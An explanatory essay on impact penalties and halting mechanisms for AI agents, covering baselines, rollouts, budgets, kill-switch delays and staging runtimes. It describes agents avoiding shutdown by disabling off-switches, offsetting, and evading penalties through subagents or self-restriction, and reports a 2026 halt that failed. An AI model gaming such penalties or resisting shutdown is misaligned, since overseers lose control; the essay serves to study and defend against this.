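The reward is at most 1, so the agent will never choose an action if it expects d to exceed 1/β, which is 100 units when β is 0.01. This cap depends on the agent's own prediction of its impact, unlike the cap in a ledger.

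### Three ways to measure a change

Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates how likely each combination of values w is if somebody switches it on, and how likely if nobody does. Its impact is the largest difference:

d = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

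The variables don't have to matter in themselves. The hope is that an agent couldn't take over the world's factories while keeping every variable at the value it would otherwise have had. Any exact combination of a billion values is extremely unlikely, so this version would mainly detect an agent that made one particular future much more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions could also work.

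Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options. Let reach(x; y) be the agent's best chance of ever getting from state x to state y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all n states:

d = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(baseline; y) − reach(actual; y), 0)

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so d is 2/4, and after breaking both it can reach only one, so d is 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would get no additional penalty for breaking the other. Relative reachability also has a discounted version, which penalizes the agent when states are still reachable but take longer to reach.

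Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward that the agent could still collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

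Turner and colleagues scale this sum by the total reward the agent could obtain if it does nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so an agent is also penalized for acquiring new abilities. The goals can even be random, because an action such as wrecking an expensive machine makes many different goals harder to achieve.

### One order under each baseline

The choice of baseline decides when a delayed effect counts. Suppose an agent orders a pump on Monday and the pump arrives on Thursday. Filters that a colleague ordered the week before arrive on Wednesday. To keep the arithmetic simple, let d be the number of deliveries by which the storeroom differs from the baseline, and let β be 1. If the agent does nothing after Monday, it pays these charges:

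| Baseline | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline measures the agent's impact against the empty storeroom on Monday morning. By Friday its penalty is 5 units, 3 of them for the colleague's filters. The agent could avoid those 3 units by refusing delivery of the filters, behavior that Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

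The inaction baseline is the storeroom as it would be if the agent had never acted. It would still contain the filters, so only the pump counts as a difference, starting when it arrives on Thursday. Until then the pending order adds no penalty, as in a budget that counts only finished effects. After that the agent receives a penalty of 1 unit for every day the pump stays. If it earns its reward on delivery, it can collect the reward, send the pump back on Friday and avoid further penalties. Undoing its own work to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein's version compares predicted futures, so it could count the pump on Monday.

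Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. It is used to measure only what the agent's latest action changed. On Monday, the storeroom is empty whether or not the agent places the order. On Thursday, the comparison is with a storeroom in which the agent acted as it did through Wednesday and then did nothing. The order was already open by then, so the pump is in both storerooms and the agent is never penalized for it.

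An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing from a given moment on. On Monday the software runs one simulation with the pump order and one without. The filters arrive in both, but the pump arrives in only one, so the agent receives a penalty on Monday. On later days the agent does nothing, so the two simulations are identical and the penalty is zero. A ledger that counts orders from authorization would also reserve the money on Monday.

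Monday's charge is exactly 1 if the software compares the two storerooms on a single later day, such as Friday. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later days, giving the state k days ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The pump makes a difference from the third day on, so the charge is

(1 − γ)(γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) = γ³

or 0.97 if γ is 0.99. Slower deliveries cost less. Capital equipment that takes 171 days to arrive, the average in the ISM survey, would count at only 18% of its value. This discount has nothing to do with whether the order might fall through, so an impact budget shouldn't copy it.

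### Effects that the agent could still prevent

A measure of lost options can treat a pending order differently from a count of deliveries. Suppose the agent can cancel the pump order until Tuesday night but can't return the pump afterwards. Under undiscounted relative reachability with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent gets no penalty on Monday because it can still cancel and so has lost no options. On Tuesday the agent does nothing and the chance to cancel lapses. The agent also does nothing that day in the baseline, so the chance lapses there too and the penalty is again zero.

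If the order had been binding from the start, the agent would have been penalized on Monday for losing the option of a storeroom without a pump. It avoids the penalty for the pump only because it had a chance to cancel the order and didn't.

Turner and colleagues describe a similar gap. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only goal in the penalty pays 1 for every step that the agent stays on. If it disables the switch at the first step, it can collect

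1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If it does nothing at the first step, the formula assumes that it then pursues the goal as well as possible, so it disables the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues put the value of this at γ/(1 − γ). The penalty is the difference:

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

In the experiments γ was 0.996, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown is 250 − 249, or 1. It is this small because the agent is compared with one that would avoid shutdown a step later anyway. A rollout keeps the comparison agent idle until after the shutdown, when it can collect no reward, so the penalty becomes 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

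### Tests in small simulated worlds

The experiments behind these proposals date from 2018 to 2020 and used simple learning or planning programs in gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares. They therefore tested the logic of each penalty, but not how a language-model agent would respond to it.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in three gridworlds. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can push the dish off the belt without losing any time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent pushed the dish off under both relative reachability and attainable utility, but it left the dish alone with the other two baselines.

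In the vase world, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The researchers tested eight versions of the penalty with each baseline. With the inaction baseline, five versions made the agent put the vase back after collecting the reward, two didn't, and one gave mixed results. The two that didn't penalized only irreversible changes. Lifting the vase is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset by putting it back. With the stepwise baseline, none of the eight versions made the agent put the vase back.

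An agent with no penalty did nearly perfectly in the vase world and fairly well in the sushi world, so these two tests show the harm a badly designed penalty can cause. A third world, where the agent must push a box out of its way, gives better evidence that a penalty can help. Without a penalty, the agent irreversibly pushed the box into a corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box to a place it could be moved back from. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world by checking which value produced the behavior they wanted, which nobody could do for harms they hadn't foreseen.

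Turner and colleagues tested delayed effects more directly by removing parts of their method one at a time. The table covers three of their five gridworlds. In one, the agent had to leave its off-switch alone, even though that meant missing its goal. Another used the vase on the belt. In the third, the agent was supposed to let a moving pallet reach a person.

| Version | Left the off-switch alone | Kept the vase safe | Let the pallet through |
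|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with stepwise baseline and rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, with inaction baseline | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |

The version without rollouts failed only the off-switch test, where the effect comes after a delay. The version that penalized only losses failed it as well, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities. But the conditions favored rollouts, because the planning programs had a perfect model of the game and simulated nine steps ahead, while the shutdown came after two.

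### How far ahead to simulate

A purchasing agent has no perfect model of its suppliers, and its orders can take months. If the software compares the two simulated worlds after 30 days, it misses an order that takes 48 days to arrive. Turner and colleagues compare the worlds at a single time, so their method can also miss a temporary effect, such as a week-long equipment rental that ends before then. Krakovna and colleagues' method covers all later times, but it penalizes an effect less the longer the effect is delayed.

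Chance makes the comparison harder. If a truck breaks down in one simulation and not in the other, the two storerooms differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some environments are so sensitive that almost any action changes the outcome. A penalty large enough to affect the agent's behavior could then stop it from doing anything. The problem is worse for more capable agents, because they can foresee more of the minor consequences of their actions.

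Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual simulations, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter whose vote decides an election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the chance of each election result is almost the same with and without the AI. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method built on this idea.

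The agent may also have a reason to corrupt its own model. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that an agent calculating its own penalty can lower that penalty by coming to believe its actions have little effect. They found little research on this.

### Doing nothing midway through a task

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The baseline therefore already includes a wrecked car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an agent that jumps can't plan its landing because the rollout assumes that it does nothing after takeoff.

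The assumption is often the right one for pending commitments. For example, it counts the full $2,400 for the three hotel rooms that become paid bookings by default.

Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's current plan instead of inaction. This would let the jumping agent land, but it would count the hotel rooms at $900 because the agent intends to cancel two. A system could use the agent's plan for physical movements and inaction for purchases, but someone would have to decide which rule applies to each action.

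### Undoing a delayed effect

Stepwise penalties have a further weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that opens the front door to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase is now the baseline. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

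With the pump, the agent can even pay more for undoing the effect. Suppose it cancels the order on Tuesday. The software compares cancelling with doing nothing, after which the pump would arrive in two days. Using the same weighted average as before, the totals are

order and keep: γ³ ≈ 0.97

order and cancel: γ³ + γ² ≈ 1.95

Cancelling doubles the agent's total penalty, even though it leaves the storeroom exactly as it would have been. A penalty that covered only losses might not apply to the cancellation, but it still wouldn't reverse the amount added on Monday. A ledger would release the reservation once the supplier confirmed the cancellation.

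#### The future-tasks method

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues returns to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. It rewards the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. Suppose a later task would take N steps from the actual state and N′ steps from the baseline state. In a world without chance, the task adds

γ^max(N, N′)

to the agent's reward, averaged over all the possible tasks and multiplied by a weight. If the agent breaks a vase, tasks that need the vase become impossible and add nothing. If a task would have been impossible anyway, such as serving sushi that a diner has already eaten, it adds nothing whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has no reason to take the diner's food. It does have a reason to close the door or cancel the pump, because both bring the world back toward the baseline.

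Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. With an exact calculation, the agent avoided all side effects and interference in four of them. The calculation ran out of memory in the fifth, where the agent had to collect three coins without getting any of three boxes stuck. When a neural network approximated the calculation there, the agent left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. None of the five gridworlds tested the door problem.

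#### Which effects the agent should undo

Going back to an inaction baseline also restores the agent's incentive to return the pump after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the reward for as long as the task stays done. If the agent loses 1 unit a day by keeping the pump, a reward of 2 units a day is enough to make it keep the pump.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects. They add that some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that earns 2 units a day also has a reason to resist being shut down.

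Lindner and colleagues would prefer to distinguish effects by their causes. The agent should leave the pump in the storeroom because having it there was the purpose of the order, while the open door was only a means of getting to the store. For tasks with a clear goal, a diagram of causes and effects could show what follows from reaching it. They leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

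Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed period, and its impact is measured against doing nothing from the start of that period. Within the period, the agent has a reason to limit the effects of its earlier actions, such as by closing a door it opened. Afterwards, it has no reason to reverse changes that other people may have come to rely on. But if the period lasts two days and the agent orders a pump that arrives on the third, the pump's effects escape the penalty.

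### Acting through a subagent

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself could do, so an agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building another agent. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, gives an example in a gridworld. The agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty is based on how easily the agent could get a robot onto a red button. If the agent is n steps from the red button and has no helper, that ability is worth γⁿ.

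With a stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid the impact penalty entirely. It assembles a helper robot, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and switches it on. None of these steps changes how quickly the agent can reach the red button, so the agent incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which a stepwise baseline never penalizes, while the helper does whatever the agent designed it to do.

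Rollouts make this harder. The agent can program the helper to behave well while the agent follows the policy used in the simulation, and to act freely once the agent departs from it. But if the simulation assumes inaction and the agent really is inactive, the helper can't tell the simulation from reality and has to keep behaving well.

With an inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty covers gains or losses in the agent's abilities. If it covers gains, the agent can stay far from the red button and send an independent helper past it. The agent has to give up control of the helper, because a helper that obeyed orders would add to the agent's own abilities. If the penalty covers losses, an independent helper is useless because it can't replace an ability the agent has lost.

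Armstrong thinks the problem goes beyond helpers, because an agent can also reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions. An agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button, because it can no longer step onto the button.

Including the helper's abilities in the penalty would require defining a helper. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder that the agent sets rolling toward the blue button, which does the same job as a helper without making any decisions. It may be better to measure the state of the world, since Naiff and Goel point out that Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables register a change no matter who causes it. But the designers then have to choose the variables, which random goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

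### From a penalty to a budget

All these methods also need a weight for the penalty. Designers could start with a weight so heavy that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might take the agent straight from inaction to dangerous behavior. There may also be no weight that makes the agent both useful and safe.

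An early version of attainable utility preservation, from 2018, tried to give the weight a clearer meaning. It measured impact in units of one small reference action, such as making a paperclip, and allowed the agent N units. With a task reward between 0 and 1, the score of a plan was

task reward − (sum of penalties) / (N × one unit)

A plan with more than N units of impact scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. This was a cumulative budget, but it counted only planned impact and left out impact that had already happened. An agent whose actions kept failing could therefore make a new plan within the budget each time and continue indefinitely. A purchasing budget that counts only settled orders has the opposite error. The corrected version added past penalties to the penalty for every new plan that involved acting, until the total reset at the end of a long period. Because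 no penalty could be negative, cancelling an order never restored any of the budget.

This budget still covered only one agent. Armstrong and Levinstein list the combined impact of many low-impact AIs as a known problem with the approach. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no similar problems remain.

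## Stopping an agent that has commitments outstanding

Budgets and penalties miss some mistakes, so an owner also needs a way to stop an agent partway through its work. Stopping it prevents it from starting anything new, but suppliers still have the orders it has already sent.

Suppose the owner halts the purchasing agent when it has $6,000 of settled purchases and $3,000 of open orders, and the runtime tries to cancel all the open ones:

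| | Amount | Least it can add | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled purchases | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Suppliers have confirmed the cancellation | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Too late to cancel | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| The cancellation may arrive too late | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Total | $9,000 | $6,800 | $8,000 |

The final total will be between $6,800 and $8,000. The ledger can work out the upper figure from numbers it already has. If C is the value of the confirmed cancellations,

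final total ≤ S + R − C = $6,000 + $3,000 − $1,000 = $8,000

The lower figure is less certain, since a supplier could still fail to deliver an order that the agent can't cancel. An inaction rollout starting at the halt could total up to $9,000, because nobody in it cancels an order.

Cancellation fees would be extra, as would spending by any helper the halt doesn't reach. If a helper is offline with $450 left in its sub-budget, the upper figure rises to $8,450.

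### The delay before a halt takes effect

An agent can keep working until a stop command takes effect. If it places a $100 order every five seconds and the command takes 35 seconds, seven more orders go out. Setting the free budget to zero is faster, because the next reservation fails even if the model is still running. But this only stops actions that pass through the ledger.

Thirty-five seconds is the limit that OpenAI gives for its own halt system, announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks model jobs across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

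1. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

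The 35 seconds therefore limit how long the model can keep producing output. An email that went out ten seconds before the halt stays sent, and a long command the model has already started could run to the end, because neither needs another request to the model. Control Room also covers OpenAI's research jobs, while the services OpenAI sells have separate shutdown procedures.

A halt can also fail completely. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown at OpenAI didn't happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In that time, an agent placing a $100 order every five seconds would place 1,800 orders worth $180,000. A ledger with $1,000 free would limit the agent to the first ten. A halt triggered by observed losses, like the circuit breaker in the simulation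 of fifty purchasing agents, may also be delayed if the losses show up late.

A spending cap at a model provider can leave a similar gap. If the provider checks the cap only when a request arrives, requests that are still running will finish and appear on the bill. Suppose the cap is $100 and $99.50 has been billed. If 20 requests are running at up to 10 cents each, the bill could reach $101.50. The overrun could be larger if the provider is slow to update its totals. The owner can avoid both problems by keeping reservations in their own ledger.

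### Cancelling orders that have already gone out

After the halt, the runtime has to request cancellation of each order that is still open. If the supplier's warehouse ships the valves before its office processes the request, the cancellation fails, no matter how early the runtime sent the request.

Suppose the $1,200 in the example is a single order that will ship at some point in the next 24 hours, with every moment equally likely, and the supplier takes four hours to process a cancellation. The chance that the order ships first is

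4 / 24 ≈ 17%

The expected cost is $200, but the ledger keeps all $1,200 reserved until the supplier replies. Each hour the runtime waits before sending the request adds $50 to the expected cost.

A halt that blocks all outgoing messages would also block cancellations, so the runtime should refuse new commitments but let cancellations through. The runtime should send the cancellations itself, using the order identifiers in the ledger, because the agent may have crashed or its behavior may be the reason for the halt.

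Stopping an agent can increase what its owner pays. If an agent has booked three hotel rooms and the owner stops it before it cancels the two spare ones, the owner may pay for all three unless the runtime cancels the spares.

### Automatic cancellation when a connection drops

A crashed trading program can't cancel its open orders, so many exchanges offer a service called cancel-on-disconnect. The trader's software sends the exchange a short message at regular intervals to show that the connection is working. If the messages stop for a set time, the exchange cancels the trader's open orders.

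After a trading agent stops, its open orders can still fill until the exchange cancels them. If the exchange expects a message from the agent every ten seconds and cancels the orders after three are missed, they can fill for about 30 seconds. A shorter limit would reduce that exposure but would also cancel good orders whenever the network had a brief fault. A purchasing agent can get similar protection by asking suppliers for holds that lapse unless somebody confirms them.

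Automatic cancellation does harm when it removes one of two offsetting orders. Suppose the copper agent holds 100 tons and has open orders to buy 50 and sell 80. If the buys fill, the connection drops, and the exchange cancels the sells, the agent is left with 150 tons and no open order to sell any.

Canceling only some of an agent's commitments can also cause damage, even when it reduces spending. Suppose an agent has hired a contractor to remove a factory's old pump on Tuesday and has ordered a new one for Wednesday. If the halt cancels the new pump but is too late to stop the contractor, the owner spends less but the factory has no pump. To prevent this, the ledger could record which commitments belong together. The runtime would then try to cancel the removal first, and cancel the new pump only after the contractor confirmed that the removal was canceled.

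### Undoing a chain of steps

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a more systematic way to back out of unfinished work in 1987. Their method, the saga, divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives the steps compensating actions C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job has to stop after step j, the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. Suppose the flight costs $500, the hotel $300 with a $40 cancellation fee, and the car $200. If the owner halts the agent after it reserves the car, the system cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight. The owner pays $40 if all three cancellations work, but could pay the full $1,000 if none does.

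The email has no compensating action that really undoes it. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have made plans.

Compensation can also fail without anyone noticing. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made compensating actions fail at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 transactions left some effects in place. Their software labeled all 43 correctly. In a similar run without the labels, the software reported 36 unclean transactions as clean. A ledger that relied on those reports would have released money that the owner might still owe.

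Finishing can be better than backing out. If the agent has booked everything except the car, finishing costs another $200 and gets the owner a holiday, while backing out costs $40 and gets the owner nothing. An owner who suspects the agent of nothing worse than slowness may prefer to let it finish the group of steps and then stop.

### Holding effects back until a check

The runtime can avoid much of this undoing by holding risky actions until it has checked the whole group they belong to. If the owner halts the agent before the check, the runtime deletes the held actions. They then add nothing to the total, and no supplier has to confirm anything.

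#### Atomix

Atomix is a runtime layer that sorts actions by whether they can be undone:

| Type of action | During the task | If the group passes | If the group is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Runs immediately | Stays in place | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable, such as a change to a local file | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |

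The agent receives a message that its email is queued and carries on. Once the group is complete, Atomix closes it to further actions and waits for all earlier groups that touch the same resources to finish. Otherwise, one agent could tell a customer that an order was on its way while another agent's earlier cancellation was still in progress.

In the most relevant test, agents prepared emails that should never go out because the task then failed or stopped. There were five causes, including a timeout, a failed tool and a plan that the agent had abandoned, with 100 trials of each:

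| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails assigned to the wrong type | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. For each cause, a method let through either all the emails it should have stopped or none of them, so the results show how the methods work but not much about how often they would fail in practice. Two other methods also scored zero, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row warns owners that the protection depends on someone assigning each tool to the right type.

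Atomix also helped agents recover when tools failed. In a simulated shop where 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects. Restoring a saved state worked about as well, at 53%, and the other methods reached at most 7%.

#### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that stages a whole task. File changes go into a copy that only the agent can see, and outgoing actions go into an outbox. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the task as a whole, including which earlier results each action was based on. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password-like key, summarize the log, and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal on its own, but the message could reveal the key.

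Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as changing a sensitive settings file or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Their versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time and detected another five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. Since the same team designed both the workflows and Cordon, it would probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Cordon didn't seem to interfere with harmless work, since scores on two ordinary benchmarks were 90.0% and 100% with it and 87.5% and 100% without it.

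Cordon's rules for recovering from a crash would also suit a halt. After a crash, Cordon leaves unsent actions unsent and doesn't repeat a sent action unless there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. If the crash interrupted a command, a person has to review what the command did.

#### Effects that a runtime can't hold back

Some actions have to run immediately because the agent needs the result. An agent can't choose a hotel near its rental car until it knows which car it has, so Atomix makes bookings at once and relies on being able to cancel them later. At a halt, these bookings carry the same cancellation races and fees as other open orders.

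Neither system can hold back an effect it can't detect. Cordon blocks tools that don't describe their effects, or records that the action went outside its control. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a similar check before effects become visible, but its guarantee of rollback or compensation covers only recoverable effects.

Even staged actions can end up half done. If a group contains payments to two contractors, Atomix releases them one after the other. The first may go through and the second may fail, or the owner may halt the agent between them. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can prevent this unless the outside services offer a way to confirm both payments together. Atomix records which payment went out, so the owner knows what to fix.

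### What the delay costs and what it removes

Atomix adds only 7.7 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds. The main delay comes from waiting for the rest of the group, since an email can't go out until the slowest of the earlier steps has finished.

In Cordon's tests, a policy of approving every risky action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting every such action reduced it to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped sooner. A person who had to read each request carefully would probably add much more than six seconds.

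Holding actions before sending them removes a smaller share of the exposure when those actions take longer to settle. Suppose an agent orders $500 of supplies a day, the runtime sends each day's orders at midnight, and suppliers take 48 days to settle. If the owner halts the agent on the afternoon of the tenth day, the runtime can delete that day's $500, which is a tenth of the open amount, but suppliers already have the other $4,500 of orders.

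Emails benefit more from a hold, because they are final almost as soon as they are sent. If an agent writes 50 emails an hour and the runtime holds each one for an hour, a halt can stop the last 50, which would otherwise have already gone out.

The check can be worth the delay even if the owner never halts the agent. If waiting until midnight costs $5 per order and the check prevents one order in 100 from wasting $900, the check saves an average of $9 per order. If it prevents only one in 200, it saves $4.50, slightly less than the delay costs.
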